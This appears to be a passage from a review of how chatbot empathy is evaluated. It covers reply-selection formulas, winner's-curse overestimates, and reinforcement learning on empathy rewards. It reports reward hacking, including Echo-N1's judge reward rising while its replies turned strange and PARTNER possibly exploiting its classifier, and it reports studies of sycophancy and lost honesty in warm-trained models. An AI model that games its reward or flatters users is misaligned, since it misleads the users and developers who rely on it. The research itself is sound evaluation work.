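Kumar and colleagues and Li and colleagues trust trained judgement of the text more than recipients' reports. Recipients can be too polite, react to a label or fail to notice what a chatbot is doing. They may also like a reply that flatters them or encourages a bad decision. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) uses expert judgement as the standard. It asked 94 adults to rate chatbot replies to people seeking help, then measured how often their majority vote matched the judgement of two experts, so any disagreement counted as a mistake by the untrained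 raters.

The wording of a question can often show whether to rely on the expert's answer or the recipient's. Whether a reply contains a question or unsolicited advice is a fact about the text, and a trained rater is likely to be better at spotting it than someone in distress. But the six Perceived Empathy questions asked experts to predict how far a reply would make its recipient feel understood, cared for and so on. The recipient's own answer is the natural way to check such a prediction, even if politeness has inflated it.

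Neither standard shows whether the reply helped the recipient. In psychotherapy, Elliott and colleagues compared both clients' and observers' ratings with the outcome of treatment. The coaching trial collected the data needed for a similar comparison with chatbots, including text scores, users' ratings and a record of what people did afterwards. But its 13 participants were far too few to show which of the two ratings predicts whether someone goes for a walk.

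## What happens when scores select replies or train chatbots

A few wrong scores have little effect on an average over thousands of replies. They matter more when software uses scores to choose which reply a user sees, or when developers train a chatbot to score higher. Both processes favour high-scoring replies, which include those the classifier overrates as well as good ones.

### How the coach chooses a line

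When the self-attachment coach needs a line, its software draws 15 candidates at random and gives each a total:

$$R = 1 \times E + 0.75 \times F + 2 \times D$$

*E* is the empathy score (the predicted level divided by 2), *F* is fluency and *D* is novelty. All three run from 0 to 1, and the user sees the line with the highest total. Alazraki and colleagues chose the weights by experiment because they gave "reasonable results".

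The most empathetic candidate doesn't always win:

| Candidate | Empathy | Fluency | Novelty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 + 0.3 + 1.2 = 2.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.375 + 1.8 = 2.675 |

B gains 0.6 points for its extra novelty, more than the 0.5 it loses on empathy. Favoring novelty can be sensible, because a sympathetic line sounds mechanical when you have already read it twice.

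Novelty often matters less than its weight of 2 suggests. The software averages the differences between each candidate and up to 50 lines the chatbot has already used. If the chatbot has used only two lines, repeating one exactly lowers novelty by 0.5 and the total by 1. With 50 saved lines, an exact repeat lowers novelty by 0.02 and the total by 0.04. One level of empathy always adds 0.5 to the total, so the classifier gains influence as the history grows. Comparing each candidate with only the most similar earlier line would avoid this.

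The fluency score penalizes repeated words, but the penalty has little effect on the total. Perplexity measures how poorly GPT-2 predicts the wording. A line with a perplexity of 25 has a fluency score of 0.25, which adds 0.19 to the total, so the penalty can lower the total by at most 0.19. A repetitive version that the classifier rated one level higher for empathy would still score higher than the original.

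Most of the 94,993 lines available to Kai, the main persona, combine sentences from different people, but the classifier was trained only on complete rewritings. A combined line might express sympathy at the start and again at the end. The classifier could easily rate such a line as strongly empathetic, and the selection rule does little to stop it from being chosen.

### Why the highest score is often too high

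Suppose 3 of the 15 candidate lines are strongly empathetic, and the classifier gives its top score to 80% of the strongly empathetic lines and 10% of the others. On average, that is 2.4 of the 3 strongly empathetic lines and 1.2 of the other 12. The classifier scores 13.2 of the 15 lines correctly, an accuracy of 88%, but a third of its top-scored lines (1.2 out of 3.6) are not strongly empathetic.

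The result depends heavily on how many good candidates there are:

| Strongly empathetic candidates | Accuracy | Top-scored lines that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 15 | 89% | 64% |
| 3 of 15 | 88% | 33% |
| 8 of 15 | 85% | 10% |

The classifier has the same error rates in every row, but its top scores are least likely to be correct in the row where its accuracy is highest. Developers who use the scores to select replies need to know how precise the top level is on the kind of candidates their software will compare.

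Selecting replies by score can still be worthwhile. With 3 good candidates, picking at random among the top-scored replies would show the user a strongly empathetic one roughly 70% of the time, compared with 20% without the classifier.

An evaluator that gives continuous scores has a similar problem, even if its errors average zero. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) considers ten bidders who each estimate the value of the same item. The highest bid comes from whoever overestimates most. A bidder with a perfect estimate wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 contests. Similarly, if ten equally good replies were scored with random errors, the top score would go to the reply the evaluator overrated most.

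Real candidates also differ in quality, so the winner is usually better than average, but not by as much as its score suggests. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the expected overestimate for an AI system that repeatedly picks the best-scoring change to itself. For replies, the formula is:

$$\text{overestimate} = (1 - \lambda)\,\sigma\,m_N$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and λ is their reliability, the share of their variance that comes from real differences in quality. The number *m<sub>N</sub>* is the average highest value in *N* draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.74 for 15 draws. The formula assumes that quality and errors both follow bell curves and are unrelated.

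If scores average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.15 and a reliability of 0.6, the highest of 15 scores will be about 0.76. That reply's real quality will be about 0.66 on average.

An evaluator's reliability depends on how much the candidates differ. If the real differences were half as large and the scoring errors stayed the same, reliability would fall from 0.6 to 0.27. The winning reply would then score about 0.69 but have a real quality of only 0.55, barely better than a reply picked at random. Chatbots often choose between replies with similar content, and evaluators agreed with people much less on matched pairs than on pairs with an obvious difference.

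Adding more candidates has limited benefits. *M<sub>N</sub>* rises to only about 3.24 for 1,000 candidates, so even with a perfect evaluator the gain would be less than twice the gain from 15. With an imperfect one, more candidates would also increase the chance of selecting a reply that it badly overrates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) recommends pessimistic selection, which marks down candidates whose scores are uncertain. The coach's developers could do this for assembled lines that look unlike anything in the training data.

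Some errors are systematic rather than random. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a model predicts past outcomes accurately, including on data held back from training, but the option with the highest predicted benefit has no benefit. Choosing that option moves the decision away from typical past cases to one where the model is badly wrong. An empathy classifier could fail in the same way if it scores ordinary replies accurately but overrates replies packed with sympathetic phrases.

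### What the coach's trial can show

Alazraki and colleagues recruited 23 volunteers who already knew self-attachment therapy. Each agreed to have four conversations with the chatbot over five days, two with Kai and two with other personas. Sixteen returned complete questionnaires.

Twelve of those 16 (75%) agreed that Kai displayed empathy throughout the conversation, 2 (about 12%) strongly agreed and 2 were neutral. In an earlier trial of the fully scripted version, only 20% agreed and 50% disagreed. Dropout alone can't explain the difference, since the 14 positive answers would still be 61% of the original 23 volunteers. Two mental health clinicians assessed both versions. Neither found the old one empathetic, but one agreed that the new one was.

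This is reasonable evidence that people found the new chatbot more empathetic, but it doesn't show how much the classifier contributed. The new version also had thousands of lines based on crowd workers' writing, characters with names and avatars, and a system for avoiding repetition. It identified users' emotions with 95% accuracy on test data, compared with 63% for the old version. Any of these changes could have made it seem more empathetic. The two versions also had separate trials, so differences between the groups of volunteers could have affected the results.

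Comparing the personas doesn't help either. Kai has about 20 times as many lines as each of the others, and 14 people rated it positively for empathy, compared with 12 for the other personas. But the software draws 15 candidates at a time for every persona, so Kai's extra lines add variety without increasing the number of candidates the classifier selects from.

A better test would set the weight on empathy to 0 for a random half of users and leave everything else the same. The crowd workers who wrote the lines were trying to sound empathetic, so those chosen without the classifier might do nearly as well.

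### Training a chatbot to score higher

In reinforcement learning, a chatbot writes replies, an evaluator gives each one a score, called a reward, and the training software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. This can gradually shift the chatbot towards whatever the evaluator overrates, whereas selection only picks from replies that already exist.

*Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes PARTNER, a system based on GPT-2 that adds or replaces sentences in volunteers' replies to make them more empathetic. Its reward is the increase in the reply's total score (0 to 6) from EPITOME's classifier, plus terms for fluency, coherence and relevance to the message.

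In one example, someone fears losing their two best friends, and a volunteer asks "What happened between you two?" PARTNER adds "That's awful." before the question and "What caused you to break?" after it. EPITOME's scale rewards the first addition as an emotional reaction and the second as an exploration, though the second is clumsy and largely repeats the volunteer's question.

PARTNER first learned to restore the most empathetic sentences after they were removed from replies. After this training, its edits raised the total EPITOME score by 0.75 on average, and reinforcement learning increased that average gain to 1.64. However, the same classifier supplied the reward and measured the result, so some of the increase could come from PARTNER learning to exploit the classifier's weaknesses.

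BLEU, which wasn't part of the reward, rose only about 9%, from 0.128 to 0.139, while the gain measured by the classifier more than doubled. BLEU measures how much the wording of PARTNER's replies overlaps with rewrites by clinical psychology students. It is a crude measure because two good replies may share few words. Human comparisons are more informative. Sharma and colleagues found that six clinical psychology students judged PARTNER's replies more empathetic than those of four other systems, but preferred expert rewrites to PARTNER's 80% to 90% of the time.

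*CheerBots* (Jhan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes another early system, which didn't rate replies for empathy. Instead, a second model simulated the user's next message, and the chatbot received a reward if the user's emotion became more positive. One version chose its replies from a set written by people. Before this training, it picked the reply that a person had given from among 100 candidates 65% of the time. Afterwards it did so only 25% of the time, yet human raters preferred the later version in 53% of comparisons and the earlier one in 28%. An automatic measure can therefore get worse while people like the replies more. However, the reward depends on how well the second model simulates users, and cheering someone up isn't always empathetic.

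*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a newer approach, in which an evaluator applies written criteria and turns its judgement into a reward. Most of these systems keep the same criteria throughout a conversation, though a user may want reassurance at first and practical advice later. *PERM* (2026) scores replies from the perspectives of the supporter, the person seeking help and a bystander. More than 70% of participants in its user study preferred the resulting chatbot.

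Shi and colleagues used PERM's code and data to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small chatbot. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote eight responses, each with a short analysis of the user's situation followed by a reply. An LLM judge, GLM-4-9B, rated how well the analysis captured the user's perspective, how warmly and clearly the reply expressed understanding, and whether it met the user's unspoken need. The empathy reward was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating reduced it sharply. For example, ratings of 1, 1 and 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale give a reward of 0.5, while their ordinary average is 0.75. The full reward also included general quality and penalized very long answers.

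| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling replies (1 to 5) | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| Factual recall | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Belief honesty | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Medical exam questions | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Writing code | 0.45 | 0.49 |

The belief honesty test checks whether a chatbot under pressure contradicts what it says elsewhere, and whether those stated beliefs are true. It has only 125 questions, so a drop of 0.06 amounts to seven or eight answers and could easily be chance. The drop in factual recall is more convincing because that test has 500 questions.

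GPT-4o rated the counselling replies, so the improvement doesn't just reflect GLM-4-9B's quirks as a judge, although the two models may share some biases. Shi and colleagues did only one training run and call the result preliminary. They also didn't run a comparison with a reward unrelated to empathy, so they can't tell whether the losses came from rewarding empathy or from reinforcement learning in general.

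Training can also go wrong more visibly through *reward hacking*, where the reward rises without any improvement in what it is supposed to measure. *Echo-N1* used an LLM judge to reward its chatbot for sounding human, and the reward kept rising while the chatbot produced strange replies. The team then trained its own judge and tested it on those replies. *Empathy-R1* (2025) uses a simpler safeguard, giving a reply the full empathy reward if its score is above a threshold and nothing otherwise. This removes the benefit of pushing a high score even higher, but an overrated reply that crosses the threshold still gets the full reward.

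Developers can create the same circularity without reinforcement learning. Shayegani and colleagues described the kind of empathy they wanted for four groups of tasks and had GPT-4o rewrite conversations to match. They fine-tuned small add-ons for existing chatbots on the rewritten conversations, then scored them with reward models trained to prefer conversations that fitted the same descriptions. For distressing, social and personal situations, Llama-3-8B's score rose from 0.27 to 0.87. The increase is good evidence that the chatbot learned the intended style, but weaker evidence that users would feel better understood. The team's general reward model, trained directly on users' ratings, correlated with those ratings at only 0.43.

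### The dispute over warmth and reliability

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) argue that warmth itself can make chatbots less reliable. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content the same, then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies. Across four tests of facts, medical knowledge and resistance to falsehoods, the warm models' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The warm models also agreed more often with users' mistaken beliefs.

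Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning alone had raised the error rates by training three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates ranging from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower.

Shi and colleagues tried a different control. They assembled a larger set of conversations from the same public source and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on the original replies, without changing their tone. They trained the same models on warm rewrites for comparison. On the four tests that Ibrahim and colleagues had used, the average changes across the three models were:

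| Test | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −7.0 points | −5.7 points |
| Factual recall | −7.0 points | −6.7 points |
| Medical exam questions | −5.0 points | −5.3 points |
| Belief honesty | −3.3 points | +5.0 points |

The honesty averages combine very different results from individual models. Training on the original replies lowered one model's score by 26 points and raised another's by 32. The other three rows are more consistent and suggest that warmth did little or no extra damage. Shi and colleagues attribute the damage to distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the tests. The models learned from long conversations, but most of the tests use single questions.

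Both results could be right. The cold controls used models with 32 billion parameters or more, while Shi and colleagues used much smaller models, which fine-tuning may damage more easily. Consistent with this, the smallest model that Ibrahim and colleagues trained for warmth lost 8.6 points on a test of general knowledge, while the larger models' scores held up.

The control replies also differed. Cold replies are direct and concise, which may help accuracy. The original replies came from ChatGPT conversations published in 2023, and a newer model could get worse just from imitating an older one. Training the same large model on original, cold and warm replies would make the answer much clearer.

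A second experiment by Shi and colleagues partly supports the case against constant warmth. They built a smaller dataset that was closer to the tests, with one version that was warm throughout and another that matched the tone to the task, giving direct answers to maths questions, firm corrections of mistakes and warm replies to emotional problems. The constantly warm models scored 7 to 29 points lower on belief honesty than the tone-matched models in all three cases. Warmth isn't necessarily the cause, because the firm corrections may have taught the tone-matched models to resist false claims. But the claim that warmth is not the root cause fits the factual recall results better than these honesty results.

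Shi and colleagues' results also provide little evidence about whether warmth increases sycophancy. Their untrained Llama model resisted the user's opinion in only 3.7% of cases, so that rate could hardly fall further.

*FIGS* (2026) gives more encouraging evidence from newer models, using prompts instead of training. It measures sycophancy separately from failures to appropriately acknowledge what a user has disclosed. A prompt asking for firm judgement and proportionate warmth cut sycophancy from 64.4% to 24.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27.4% to 8.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Failures of acknowledgement did not become more common, occurring in no more than 2 of 110 replies.

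A neutral, factual prompt reduced sycophancy by a further 5 to 18 points across the four models tested, but it raised Gemini's failures of acknowledgement by 40.9 points. Some trade-off between warmth and avoiding sycophancy therefore remained, though the models could be warm and much less sycophantic than before.

### Checks that fit the use

When automatic empathy scores are used to compare chatbots, people should also rate a sample of replies from each one. An automated scorer may consistently score one chatbot's style too high, and averaging over more replies won't remove that error. If the human ratings rank the chatbots differently, the automatic averages are not a safe basis for choosing between them.

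When developers use empathy scores to select replies, they can test the selection rule by showing people the selected reply next to a random candidate from the same set, without saying which is which. This tests the rule on the replies that users will see. If people prefer the selected reply in 60 of 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 69%, so the rule may barely help. With the same 60% preference over 400 pairs, the interval would be about 55% to 65%. The raters should be recipients where possible.

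A second evaluator that is not used to select replies can estimate how much the first one overrates the replies it selects. In the earlier example, the winning reply scored 0.76, but its real quality was about 0.66. An unbiased second evaluator using the same scale would give such replies about 0.66 on average.

A second evaluator is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two classifiers trained on EPITOME could both overrate stock phrases, so a classifier trained on other raters' labels would be a better choice. Developers also need to keep the second evaluator out of later decisions. If they repeatedly choose the chatbot version it scores highest, they will start selecting for its errors too.

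A second evaluator and human comparisons are also useful when training a chatbot on empathy scores, as are tests of factual accuracy, honesty and sycophancy before and after training. A judge's impression of accuracy isn't enough. Shi and colleagues included one in their reward, but the judge had no correct answers to check against, and factual recall still fell. A control run with the same data and no empathy target would show which losses come from training itself. Developers should also read samples as the reward rises, since strange replies may be obvious to a person long before they affect the score.

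The separate check for harm should cover users' messages as well as the chatbot's replies. Alazraki and colleagues warn that the coach could respond inappropriately to someone at risk of self-harm, and recommend detecting messages that suggest this risk and directing the user to support services. That check has to come before the software chooses a line, because the software selects for empathy, fluency and novelty and could choose a high-scoring line that ignores a user's suicidal message.
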